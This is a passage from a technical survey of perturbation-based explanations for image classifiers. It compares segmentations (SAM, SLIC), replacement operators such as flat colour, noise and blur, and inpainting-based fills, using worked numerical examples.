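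SAM did worse than some of its rivals on one test, in which Knab and colleagues removed regions one by one until the label changed. The area under the score curve, where lower is better, was 1.12 with SAM, 0.81 with SLIC and 0.79 with watershed. With three variants of LIME, SAM's figure fell to between 0.44 and 0.50 while the others barely changed, and Knab and colleagues don't explain why.

Their user study had 87 participants, 59 from Amazon's crowdwork platform and 28 from near the research group. Each participant ranked five explanations for each of 20 images, from 1 (least effective) to 5 (most effective). SAM's segments averaged 4.16 and came first in 60% of the rankings, followed by Felzenszwalb's with an average of 3.25 and SLIC's with 3.01. But participants were asked which pictures best explained the concept the model had predicted. A clean cut-out of a gorilla fits that description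 even if the network used something else to make its prediction, so the study measures which regions people prefer, not whether the explanations are correct.

### Shapley values over SAM's segments

A year earlier, Sun, Ma and colleagues had used SAM's segments with Shapley values in *Explain Any Concept*. A Shapley value is a region's average effect on the class score over all orders in which the regions could be added. In the retriever photo, with the lawn and owner kept grey, the score might be 0.01 with the head and body hidden, 0.72 with only the head visible, 0.15 with only the body visible and 0.84 with both. The head adds 0.71 if it comes first and 0.69 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.70, the average of the two. The body's is 0.13.

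With dozens of segments there are far too many orders to try them all, and even with sampling, computing one explanation with the original network took more than 24 hours. Sun and colleagues therefore train a small surrogate for each image. It converts a list of visible segments into features like those the network computes, then passes them to the network's unchanged last layer. The method takes about four minutes per image, but it needs access to the inside of the network.

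For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, their method scored 83.4 out of 100 on insertion, against 76.6 for LIME with superpixels, and 23.8 on deletion, against 25.3. It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from SAM, because the surrogate seems to account for a good part of it. In a separate experiment that kept the segments but used an ordinary linear surrogate, insertion fell from 81.8 to 78.1. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, since the full method's deletion score was 23.8 in one and 12.5 in the other.

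Knab and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because their method and Sun's both start from SAM. In a test on 50 images with a ResNet, removing the explanation changed the label for 38 images with Sun's method and 27 with theirs. Sun's explanations were also smaller, covering 11% of the image compared with 25% for theirs, but each took 327 seconds to produce instead of 8. How a method scores the segments can evidently matter as much as the segments themselves.

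Like the other study, Sun's user study measured clarity. Six graduate students picked the most understandable of eight explanations for 200 images, with three students judging each image. At least two of the three agreed on 184 images, and they chose the SAM-based explanation for 137 of those. They chose the runner-up, a gradient-based method, for 13.

Later methods vary the segmenter and the scoring. *LCE* (2024) applies the approach to ultrasound images and uses few enough segments to compute Shapley values directly, without a surrogate. Replacing segments with black caused a problem, because the classifier classified a completely black image as a benign tumour with 96% probability. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) works with models that answer questions about images. It takes its regions from Mask2Former, another segmentation model, which finds about seven objects per image, and replaces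 them with generated content.

### When the outlines don't match what the classifier uses

People divide a photo into objects, but a classifier may respond to a texture, the surroundings or a detail that spans two objects. Suppose it recognises a dog walker by the hand holding the leash. The region for the person includes the hand, and the region for the dog may include the leash. If it does, covering either region lowers the score, so the map highlights the whole person and the whole dog, even though covering only the small patch where the hand meets the leash would have the same effect.

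A neat map can therefore be less accurate than an untidy one. *ExSum* (2022) treats agreement with human expectations as separate from correctness, and the same distinction applies to the overlap scores for the blood smears.

The way SAM's masks are processed can make this worse. Suppose the classifier that takes snow as a sign of wolves gives a husky on snow a "wolf" score of 0.90. Covering the animal lowers the score to 0.85, covering the snow lowers it to 0.15, and covering both lowers it to 0.05. If SAM produces no mask for the snow, the fourth step of DSEG-LIME assigns the snow to the nearest segment, probably the animal. The combined region then gets an attribution of 0.85, nearly all of it due to the snow. Keeping the two regions separate would have revealed the classifier's mistake, because the score drops by 0.75 when the snow is covered and by only 0.05 when the animal is.

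Masking an object along its exact outline also leaves a silhouette. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) compared ways of choosing regions to cover on ImageNet photos, and all the superpixel methods did worse than random choice, probably because the object's shape remained visible. A grey hole in the shape of a dog could cause the same problem. Extending the mask slightly beyond the outline helps, as *Inpainting Insights* (2026) does with generated replacements.

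One defence of object segments is that their outlines only determine which question the experimenter asks. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) says that a segmentation has to be relevant to its explanatory question. If the question is whether the owner affects the prediction, the owner's outline is the right region. The change in score after covering it is a real measurement even if the classifier uses only the sleeve, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses the whole person.

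A finer level can then show which parts of an object mattered. Knab and colleagues use an image of a cross between a horse and a zebra, which EfficientNetB4 labels "zebra". At the top level, their method highlights the whole animal, which doesn't explain why the network predicted "zebra" rather than a horse class. When the animal is divided into parts, the method highlights the ones with zebra-like patterns.

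The more detailed explanations did worse on both tests. At the second level, the classifier kept its label on 63 of the 100 images when only the explanation was visible, down from 77 at the top level, and changed it on 45 when the explanation was missing, down from 72. The explanations covered almost as much of the image as before (16% against 17%), so the 72 at the top level seems to depend on removing a whole object at once. Refinement also works only where SAM found parts, and in one example a banana stayed in one piece.

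Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) argue in *ShapBPT* that LIME can't correct a bad division of the image, because it doesn't change the regions in response to what it learns from the classifier. Their method starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges neighbouring regions, preferring pairs that are small, compact and similar in colour, until one region covers the image. These merges form a tree. The method then works back down the tree, always splitting the region with the largest total attribution, until it has used up a fixed number of runs of the classifier. The regions therefore become finest where the classifier responds most. The tree is still based on colour, so the borders have the usual weaknesses of superpixels, but the same splitting rule could be used with a tree of objects and parts.

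None of this helps if the important evidence lies outside every region. A simple check is to keep only the named objects and run the classifier again. With only the retriever's head and body visible, the score is 0.84, slightly above the original 0.80, so the dog is sufficient for the prediction. If the score had fallen to 0.30, the background would need a closer look. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) includes a similar check in its method. It uses SAM to find concepts that people can understand and measures how far those concepts suffice to explain the predictions.

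### Overlaps, background and unequal sizes

When two masks overlap, the user has to decide which one the shared pixels belong to, since LIME may keep one region while replacing the other. DSEG-LIME avoids this conflict by putting parts below their objects in the tree. *LCE* drops the smaller of two segments that overlap by more than 90%, which removes duplicates but can also remove a dog's head when the whole dog is another segment. To keep both, the user can subtract the head from the dog and use "head" and "dog without head" as regions.

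Pixels without a mask are best kept as a background region, or as several if they fill much of the photo. LIMEcraft does this with a separate setting for the area outside the outline, and *Region-Based Representations Revisited* combines SAM with SLIC to cover more of the image without adding many regions. Placing the points better also helps. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* used superpixels to place them and raised the coverage of street scenes from 63% to 91%, with 882 points per image instead of 1,024 and about the same number of masks. Sometimes SAM fails altogether, as with a photo of a hermit crab on sand, which it returned as one segment. Knab and colleagues got a usable explanation for that photo only with SLIC.

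A fixed minimum segment size has different effects at different resolutions. In a 224 by 224 image, a minimum of 500 pixels is about 1% of the area, or a square of roughly 22 by 22. A watermark of 15 by 15 pixels would fall below this limit and be merged into a neighbouring region. Lowering the limit or adding the watermark by hand as its own region would keep it separate.

Large segments tend to get large attributions because masking them hides more of the image. If covering a dog of 20,000 pixels lowers the score by 0.60 and covering a ball of 1,000 pixels lowers it by 0.10, the dog matters more in total, but the ball matters over three times as much per pixel. Both figures are worth reporting. For the same reason, deletion and insertion curves should plot the score against the fraction of the area removed or restored, not the number of segments. Otherwise a method can score better just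 by putting the largest object first. One can also cover a patch of lawn with the same outline as the dog. If that lowers the score by 0.20, size and shape may account for part of the dog's 0.60.

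## Replacing a region with a constant colour, noise or blur

An image network needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a region means replacing it with something else. The choice of replacement can greatly change the result. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, took a photo that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability and painted over every segment except one. The probability was still 77% when they painted each hidden segment in its own average colour, but only 9% when they painted them all black.

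### The three operators

Fong and Vedaldi give a formula for each of the usual replacements. The new colour of pixel u is

constant: m(u)·x(u) + (1 − m(u))·μ

noise: m(u)·x(u) + (1 − m(u))·η(u)

blur: Σ g(v − u)·x(v), where g has standard deviation σ₀·(1 − m(u))

x(u) is the original colour of pixel u, and m(u) is the mask's value there. The constant μ is an average colour, and η(u) is a random number drawn separately for each pixel from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In the blur formula, the sum runs over all pixels v, and g is a set of Gaussian weights that add up to 1 and are largest close to u. The maximum standard deviation σ₀ is 10 pixels in Fong and Vedaldi's experiments.

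Their paper prints the blur's standard deviation as σ₀·m(u), which would blur the pixels where m is 1 and keep those where m is 0. The mask has the opposite meaning in the other two formulas. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, write the same operator with 1 − m(u), so the printed version is almost certainly an error.

When the mask contains only zeros and ones, the blur formula above amounts to pasting in pixels from a blurred copy of the photo. For values in between, it applies a weaker blur. At m = 0.5 the blur is 5 pixels, which removes fine fur almost completely, whereas an equal mix of the original and the blurred copy would keep at least half the contrast of every detail, however fine. Fong and colleagues compute the blur quickly by preparing a stack of increasingly blurred copies and interpolating between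 them.

| Replacement | What it removes | What survives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flat colour | Colour and detail | The region's outline | Sharp edges and a flat area |
| The region's own mean colour | Detail | Average colour and outline | A flat area, usually with weaker edges |
| Independent noise | Colour and detail | The region's outline | Fine texture |
| Blur | Fine detail | Coarse colour and shape | An unusually soft patch |

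### How much a blur removes

The effect of a blur depends on the size of the detail. Suppose a region contains smooth light and dark stripes that repeat every P pixels. Each blurred pixel is a weighted average of its surroundings, so it mixes light stripes with dark ones. Averaging a cosine wave with Gaussian weights gives the same wave with less contrast, and the fraction that survives is

exp(−2π²σ²/P²)

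| Period of the pattern | σ = 5 | σ = 10 | σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 40 pixels | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 100 pixels | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 200 pixels | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

If stripes range from 60 to 180 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a blur with σ = 10 pixels turns those with a period of 8 pixels into an even grey of 120. Stripes with a period of 40 pixels still range from about 103 to 137, and those with a period of 100 pixels from about 71 to 169. A brown head 50 pixels wide in front of a pale wall behaves roughly like half of a 100-pixel wave. The blur removes its eyes and fur but leaves a brown blob of about the right size in the right place.

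To cut a pattern to 5% of its contrast, σ has to be about 0.39 times its period, or 39 pixels for a period of 100. Doubling a photo's resolution in each dimension doubles the period of every pattern in pixels, so σ has to double to have the same effect.

Blurring affects small regions differently because it mixes in pixels from outside them. *Hide and Seek*, a 2026 paper on concept-based explanations, notes that pixels near a mask's boundary take on colour from outside the mask.

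When a Gaussian blur with σ = 10 pixels is applied to a 15-pixel square watermark, only about 30% of the blur's weight at the centre falls on the watermark, so the blur mostly fills it with the surrounding colours. At the centre of a 100-pixel square, nearly all the weight falls inside the region, and its average colour survives. A blur therefore hides a small region more thoroughly than a large one, which can make large objects look less important than they are.

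The colours that survive blurring can matter a lot to a classifier. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that learns a mask of pixels sufficient for a prediction when the rest of the photo is heavily blurred. With a blur of σ = 20 outside the mask, a photo of a spaniel scored 0.93 and one of a coucal, a bird, scored 1.00. With the same masks and grey in place of the blur, the scores were 0.34 and 0.26. The paper attributes the gap to the masks' reliance on the coarse context in the blur. The grey itself may also have lowered the scores, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

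A blur can also add a false cue. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), agents trained by trial and error sometimes mistook the blurred spot for their target. The researchers instead filled the spot from an average of many frames recorded while the agents were running. This works when the scene stays much the same from frame to frame, but an average of unrelated photos is close to plain grey.

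Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur partly because the sharp contrasts of flat colours and noise make it easier for a search over masks to find patterns that fool the network. They also compared blur with the standard grey square on about 20,000 photos. The highest point of the map fell on an object of the right class in 45.4% of cases with blur and 44.5% with grey. They applied the blur in soft-edged circles, so the shape may explain some of this small difference.

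### When a colour resembles what it covers

LIME's default is to paint each hidden superpixel in its own mean colour. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what this does for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With enough perturbed images, LIME's coefficient for superpixel j is

βj = Σ λu·(ξu − ξ̄u)

The sum runs over the pixels u in the superpixel, where λu is the model's weight for a pixel, ξu is its original value and ξ̄u is its replacement. For example, a superpixel might have four pixels with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each with a weight of 3. If each value is replaced with their mean, 0.5, the differences are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. These add up to zero, so the coefficient is zero, and it would be zero even if every weight were 3,000.

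The same superpixel gets a coefficient of 6 when it is replaced with black (0) and −6 when it is replaced with white (1). The model hasn't changed, but black measures the effect of the region's brightness compared with darkness, while white compares it with something even brighter. Replacing the region with its mean colour measures only the effect of the pattern inside it. If the weights were 1, 1, 1 and 5, the brightest pixel would count for more than the others and the mean-colour coefficient would be 1.2.

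A fixed colour has the same problem wherever the photo already has that colour. Garreau and Mardaoui used LIME to explain a linear model's output for a handwritten digit, with black as the replacement colour. The model's weights increased towards the lower right corner. A completely black superpixel in that corner got a coefficient of zero in all five runs, although the model's weights there were among the highest.

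Any classifier gives the same score to the same picture, so a region that looks like its replacement will always seem unimportant. Sokol and Flach point out that this makes plain or out-of-focus backgrounds almost impossible to hide with their mean colour. For example, a patch of even snow still looks like snow after it is filled with its mean colour. If a classifier takes snow as a sign of wolves, LIME's default of filling regions with their mean colour could miss the mistake that the explanation was supposed to reveal.

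### Eight ways of colouring

To see how common the problem is, Sokol and Flach tested eight colourings on 100 ImageNet photos with the network Inception v3. Six were fixed colours: black, white, red, green, blue and pink. The seventh gave each segment a random colour, and the eighth gave each segment its own mean colour. They divided each photo into between 5 and 40 SLIC segments and hid more and more of them, choosing the segments at random 20 times at each step. They measured the mean squared difference between the top class's original probability and its new probability.

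Filling each segment with its mean colour changed the predictions least at every number of segments. The other seven colourings gave results nearly identical to one another. The gap between them and the mean colour grew as the segments became smaller, because a small patch of a photo is usually close to one colour. With 40 segments, a person can often still recognise the subject of a photo painted in mean colours.

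Sokol and Flach conclude that explanations should avoid the mean colour. But their measure can't show that the other colours are good replacements, since it counts every change in the score, including changes caused by the replacement colour itself. The similar averages also don't mean that the colour is irrelevant for a particular photo, because red may have little effect on most classes and still raise the score for "strawberry".

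### Borrowing a colour from the surroundings

The obvious way to make an object disappear is to fill it with the colour of its surroundings. In *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, Chaves looked for photos in which replacing a superpixel with its own mean colour fails to hide the object. Chaves checked 5,500 ImageNet photos by eye, searched automatically for photos that barely change when every superpixel is replaced this way, and found 12 clear failures. In one, a black tarantula on a pale background filled a single superpixel, so the mean colour left a black spider-shaped patch, and "tarantula" was still among the network's five most probable classes. When the superpixel was filled with the average colour of its neighbours instead, no kind of spider was in the top five.

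Chaves then tried seven other colours on the 12 photos and judged by eye whether LIME now found the right region.

| Replacement colour | Better explanations, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Picked by hand to match the background | 11 |
| Mean of the whole photo | 9 |
| Mean of the neighbouring superpixels | 10 |
| Median of all superpixels | 9 |
| Median of the pixels at the photo's border | 10 |
| Median of the superpixels at the border | 11 |
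| Median of the neighbouring superpixels | 11 |

The median here is the colour with the smallest total distance to all the others. Its advantage over the mean is that it is always one of the existing colours. If half of a region's neighbours are blue and half are yellow, their mean is a grey that matches neither.

The scores don't always match the judgements by eye. The neighbours' median looked like the best automatic choice, but on a photo of a laptop, hiding the five regions ranked highest with it raised the laptop's probability by 0.13. With the other six colours, hiding the top five regions lowered the probability by 0.25 to 0.33. On 500 ordinary photos, the neighbours' median had a slightly worse deletion score than LIME's default. The 12 photos were chosen because the default fails on them, so almost any other colour should look better on them.

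*Inpainting Insights* reports tests of eight fixed replacement colours on a photo of a band-aid: black, the mean colour of the superpixel, of its neighbours or of the whole photo, and four kinds of median. None of them led LIME to rank the band-aid first, and neither did a colour picked by hand. The band-aid filled one superpixel, so painting it a different colour only produced a band-aid of a different colour, which was still identifiable by its shape.

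This example is a single photo, and a ranking that puts the wrong region first can still be useful. In Chaves's measurements, hiding the top five regions lowered the band-aid's probability by 0.19 to 0.25 with the flat colours and by 0.24 with generated content. But the explanations made with all eight colours would have misled someone who wanted to know whether the network had recognised the band-aid itself.

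### Noise and shuffled pixels

Independent noise hides a region's original colours but adds far more fine contrast than most photos contain, because it changes at every pixel, while neighbouring pixels in a photo usually have similar colours. The strength of the noise varies a lot between studies. *Hide and Seek* adds Gaussian noise of 20 brightness levels to a black fill. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), a study of how replacements affect evaluation scores, includes uniform noise over the full range from 0 to 1, which has a standard deviation of about 74 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

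It also tests Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This suits a network whose inputs have been rescaled to the same mean and standard deviation, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, about two-thirds of the noise values fall outside the range. These can cause errors that are hard to notice. For example, in an image format that stores only whole numbers from 0 to 255, −5 can turn into 251, which makes a nearly black pixel nearly white. Clipping the noise to the valid range prevents this.

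*Hide and Seek* also blurs the noise, to remove the region's content as thoroughly as noise does while keeping the smooth look of a blurred patch. At the paper's setting of σ = 20, however, the blur averages each value over roughly 5,000 pixels. This shrinks variations of 20 levels to about 0.3, leaving a practically flat colour.

*Back to the Baseline* also includes the option of shuffling the pixels within a region, which keeps the original colours but destroys their arrangement. For example, a shuffled patch of lawn has the same greens but no visible blades of grass. Shuffling can therefore show whether a classifier needs the pattern or only the colours.

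The meaning of a replacement also depends on the kind of image. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) compares five replacements for detecting floods in radar images, including the lowest value in the image and the average value of a chosen class. Calm water usually looks dark on radar, so the lowest value may make dry land look flooded. The average value of dry land would better test what the detector would do if a flooded area were dry.

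### Separating lost information from artefacts

A stronger replacement removes more information but also tends to make the picture less natural. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to measure how much of the damage comes from the replacement itself. They first blurred whole ImageNet photos increasingly strongly and chose σ = 14, where a ResNet-50's accuracy fell to zero. By the formula above, a 100-pixel pattern still keeps 68% of its contrast at this blur. The network can't recognise a photo from these coarse shapes alone, but it may still use them when other parts of the photo are sharp.

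Next, they ranked the pixels of each photo by importance and blurred the highest-ranked ones first, up to 40% of the image. F is the area above the resulting accuracy curve, so it is large if accuracy falls quickly. U is the same area when the lowest-ranked pixels are blurred first. Each area is the sum of a loss from missing information and a loss from artefacts, and only the total can be measured directly.

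To separate them, Brocki and Chung gave each photo the mask of another, randomly chosen photo and shifted it by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. A borrowed mask contains no information about where the object is, so blurring its highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels should remove about the same amount of information. If the two areas, F′ and U′, still differ, the reason must be that one pattern of blurred pixels causes more artefacts than the other. This gives an upper limit for the artefact part of F:

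artefacts in F ≤ U + max(F′ − U′, 0)

The reasoning is that the artefacts in F equal those in U plus the difference F′ − U′, and that the artefacts in U can't exceed U. To keep the limit low, Brocki and Chung always took U and U′ from the ranking method with the smallest U. The table shows their results, multiplied by 100. The first four methods rank pixels by gradients.

| Ranking method | F | Limit for artefacts | Loss from missing information |
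|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 17.3 | 1.0 | 16.3 to 17.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 16.8 | 1.0 | 15.8 to 16.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.8 | 1.6 | 13.2 to 14.8 |
| Plain gradient | 12.6 | 1.7 | 10.9 to 12.6 |
| Random | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 to 8.1 |

Artefacts explain at most 6% of the damage for SmoothGrad, but up to 37% for the random ranking. The ranges of the top two methods overlap, so either could be better. The other gaps between methods are too large for artefacts to explain.

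The limit depends on the assumption that, on average, a borrowed mask causes artefacts as strong as those from the photo's own mask. This could fail for object segments, because a mask that follows a dog's outline leaves a dog-shaped patch where the dog was, but in another photo the same patch has no connection with the scene. Brocki and Chung also calculated these limits only for blur and for masks built from single pixels, so a grey superpixel could cause much stronger artefacts.

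### Choosing a replacement

The right replacement depends on what the experimenter wants to test. A blur just strong enough to remove fur or stripes is a good way to test whether a classifier relies on them, because it leaves the rest of the object in place. *Hide and Seek* tests whether a classifier relies on colour by shifting the hue and leaving the structure alone. Testing whether a classifier uses an object at all requires a replacement that also removes the coarse colour and shape, which rules out a weak blur and the object's own mean colour.

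Two quick checks can reveal an unsuitable replacement before the slower work of computing attributions. The first measures how much each region differs from its replacement. If the difference is tiny, an attribution near zero doesn't show whether the region matters. The second replaces the whole photo and runs the classifier once. If the retriever photo still scores 0.60 in mean colours, the replacement leaves too much of the dog. If a plain black image gets a confident label, as it did when the ultrasound classifier labelled it a benign tumour, black is evidence for that class and a different colour is needed. A replacement that passes both checks can still introduce bias, which needs further tests.

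It also helps to test the same regions with at least two replacements. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of detectors for conservation monitoring, uses a constant fill, noise and blur on superpixels, and extends each mask by 2 pixels to ensure it covers the region. Fong and Vedaldi learned their masks with blur, then simplified them and tested them on 5,000 photos with all three replacements. The scores fell quickly each time, which suggests that the masks covered regions that matter and didn't just depend on a quirk of the blur.

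The two replacements should have different weaknesses. Mean colour and blur are a poor pair because both preserve the region's coarse colours. Blur and a flat colour far from the region's own are a better pair. Flat black and flat white are also better, since few regions resemble both.

Suppose that covering the retriever's head with grey lowers the score by 0.55, but blurring it with σ = 10 lowers it by only 0.15. Repeating the blur with σ = 30 is more useful than averaging the two drops, which would hide the disagreement. For a pattern that repeats every 100 pixels, the stronger blur leaves 17% of the contrast instead of 82%. If the drop grows to 0.50, the classifier was probably still using the head's coarse colour and shape after the first blur. If it stays near 0.15, the grey patch itself may have caused much of the larger drop, which can be tested by filling the region with a second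 colour or noise.

Even when different replacements give similar results, those results can be misleading if every replacement leaves the same clue behind. In the band-aid test, all eight colours gave the result that something else mattered more, because each one preserved the outline. A wider mask can hide the outline, and so can generated content that continues the background across the gap.

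## Replacing a region with generated content

Inpainting fills a region with content that a generative model predicts from the rest of the image, so it leaves no grey square or blurred patch. The experiment then measures what score the classifier would give if the region had held something else that could believably be there, rather than how the score responds to grey.

### An average over plausible fills

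Many different fills are usually plausible, so the score without a region is an average over all of them:

p(c | rest) = Σ P(fill | rest) · p(c | rest, fill)

The sum runs over every possible fill. P(fill | rest) is the probability of that fill given the visible part of the image, and the last factor is the class score with the fill in place. The attribution is the original score minus this average. There are too many possible fills to list, so in practice a generator draws a few at random and the experimenter averages their scores.

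If we hide only the head in the retriever photo, the generator still receives the body as input, so it usually fills the gap with a dog's head.

| Fill | Probability | Score for "golden retriever" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever's head | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Labrador's head | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Another breed's head | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The average is 0.48 + 0.045 + 0.005 = 0.53, so the head's attribution is 0.27, compared with 0.55 when the fill was grey. It is lower because the body already indicates a golden retriever, and the attribution only measures what the head adds beyond what the generator could predict. Measuring the effect of removing the dog requires masking the whole dog.

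A single draw gives an attribution of 0, 0.65 or 0.75, none of which is close to 0.27. The standard deviation is 0.33 for one draw, about 0.10 for an average of ten and 0.03 for an average of a hundred. More draws help only if they vary. A generator that always returns the most probable fill would restore the golden retriever's head every time, and the attribution would stay at 0 however often we repeated the test.

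*Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) calls a fixed fill single imputation and random draws multiple imputation, terms borrowed from statistics. In experiments on classifying data with missing values, *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (2019) found that averaging a classifier's output generally works better than filling in one value.

### Sampling small patches

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's 2008 method draws replacement values without regard to the rest of the input. For a photo, that means pasting in whatever another photo has at the same place. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) instead draw fills that depend on the surrounding pixels. They slide a 10 by 10 pixel patch across the image and model the 14 by 14 patch around it with a multivariate Gaussian, which captures how pixels vary together. Given the 96 pixels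 in the border, they draw ten fills for the inner patch and average the classifier's scores. A pixel's attribution is the mean over all the patches that contain it.

They measure the change in log odds, which they call the weight of evidence:

WE = log₂(p/(1 − p)) − log₂(q/(1 − q))

Here p is the original score and q is the average over the fills. In the retriever example, the odds fall from 4 to 1.13, so the weight of evidence is 2.00 − 0.17 = 1.83.

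Replacing a patch with generated content gives it a high attribution only if it affects the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. In a picture of a saxophone, fills pasted from other photos gave high attributions to easily predictable pixels, while generated fills produced a map that kept closer to the instrument.

The method is very slow. A 224 by 224 image has 46,225 positions for the patch, so ten fills at each require 462,250 runs of the classifier. Zintgraf and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, a small network, and 70 for VGG. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) adds that the Gaussian depends only on the local patch, although the same patch can mean different things in different scenes. A border two pixels wide contains too little information for a generator to work out what should replace a whole head.

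### Filling regions of any shape

By 2018, neural networks could fill large holes in an image in one pass. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses one in a method called FIDO. FIDO gives every pixel a probability of staying visible, draws random masks from these probabilities and uses the network to fill in the hidden pixels. It then adjusts the probabilities until a small visible region is enough to keep the class score high. Explaining one image takes about a minute.

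The fill methods were first tested by hiding random pixels in 1,000 photos, which shouldn't remove the object. The correct class kept a higher probability when either of the two neural generators filled in the hidden pixels than when they were replaced with the mean colour, blur or noise.

The explanations did badly on one measure and very well on another. To measure localisation, Chang and colleagues drew the smallest box around the highlighted pixels and compared it with a box drawn by a person. With their strongest generator, the box was wrong in 57.0% of photos. The mean colour gave 53.1%, and a box always placed in the centre gave 46.9%. The second measure was Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric:

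log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

The area a is the fraction of the image inside the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, and p is the class score after cropping the photo to this box and enlarging it. Lower values of the metric are better. For example, a box that covers 10% of the image and has a class score of 0.80 gets ln 0.10 − ln 0.80 = −2.30 + 0.22 = −2.08. FIDO averaged −0.021 when it replaced regions using the strongest generator, 0.766 with blur and 0.836 with the mean colour.

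In a photo of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO highlighted parts of the net around the fish. The localisation test counts this as a mistake, but a classifier may well have learned to associate nets with tench, because people photograph tench in nets.

### Inpainting inside older methods

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) changed only the fill in three existing methods: the sliding patch, LIME, and a simplified form of Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask. They generated the new fill with the inpainter DeepFill and used 2,000 photos from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes.

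They began with 1,000 photos of birds, replaced the bird in each, and counted how often a classifier still named the right species.

| Replacement for the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

According to the paper's summary, blurred and greyed birds are three times more recognisable than inpainted ones, but this is true only of blurred birds, and the factor for greyed birds is 1.5. Noise made the birds least recognisable, perhaps because it disturbs the whole prediction. Some of the remaining 8.9% may also come from the classifier relying on the habitat.

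The next table compares the explanations. Localisation error is again the share of wrong boxes, and lower is better in every column.

| Method and fill | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch, grey | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.256 |
| Sliding patch, inpainted | 38.95% | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| LIME, grey | 28.05% | 0.136 | 0.192 |
| LIME, inpainted | 26.55% | 0.117 | 0.158 |
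| Learned mask, blurred | 24.4% | 0.153 | 0.198 |
| Learned mask, inpainted | 24.03% | 0.131 | 0.187 |

Inpainting helped everywhere, though not always by much. The learned mask's gain in localisation was about seven photos out of 2,000. The sliding patch with inpainting barely beat a box around the whole image, which had an error of 39.7%. The deletion scores are better evidence because that test replaced pixels with a flat value, which gave inpainting no built-in advantage. On Places365, the grey sliding patch did worse than a random map (0.256 against 0.215), and inpainting corrected this. The paper's text ranks the learned mask first on deletion too, but LIME with inpainting has better reported scores on both datasets.

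Agarwal and Nguyen found that in 100,000 of LIME's grey-patched images, the top label was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom) about a fifth of the time, whatever the photo showed. With inpainting, the top labels were spread almost evenly over the classes. Even outside the object's bounding box, a sliding patch 53 pixels wide changed the score by an average of 0.09 with grey and 0.04 with inpainting.

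### When only the object stays visible

Inpainting works much better for filling a hole in the background than for generating a background around an object. Agarwal and Nguyen took 50 bird photos, kept only the bird and used DeepFill to fill in the rest. The new backgrounds contained feathers and beaks, apparently copied from the bird. DeepFill had learned to fill holes using the surrounding image, and only the bird was left to draw from.

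This undermines tests of sufficiency. If a fragment of wing keeps the score at 0.90, the reason may be that the inpainter has painted more bird around it. FIDO searches for exactly such fragments. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore search for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction, and their version had a lower localisation error than FIDO, 24.03% against 27.9%. (FIDO's 57.0% in its own paper comes from a different procedure, in which even a box around the whole image was wrong 59.7% of the time.)

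Chang and colleagues had also considered searching for a region to remove, but they preferred the other search because removal gave more scattered specks, especially with the mean colour. They suspect that removal is too easy. An optimiser can lower one class's score by raising any of the other 999, and changing a few odd pixels may be enough to do that. Both complaints seem justified, so a user has to choose between a removal search that a few odd pixels may satisfy and a search that relies on the generator for something it does badly.

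### Widening the mask

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau use a newer inpainter, LaMa, in LIME and call the resulting method LILI. LaMa has 27 million parameters, which is small for a generator, and part of each layer processes the whole image at once. Speed matters because LILI uses LaMa to fill in all 1,000 of LIME's perturbed images.

A good inpainter can rebuild the object it is meant to remove, because superpixels rarely follow an object's edge exactly and a thin rim of it stays visible. In a photo of three rose hips, the inpainter LaMa rebuilt the fruit from the leftover red edges, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. Widening the mask by 8 pixels on every side made LaMa paint background instead, and the confidence fell sharply.

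LILI computes the widened version of each superpixel once, before it draws any masks. Whenever a superpixel is off, LaMa fills the widened area, which also covers parts of neighbouring superpixels. A square of 30 by 30 pixels grows in area by 44% if we add 3 pixels on each side and by 135% if we add 8. A watermark of 15 by 15 pixels nearly doubles in area if we add 3.

Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's internal features for two sets of images. A low value means that these statistics are similar. The researchers compared 10,000 real photos with 50,000 perturbed ones.

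| Replacement | FID |
|---|---|
| LaMa | 6.7 |
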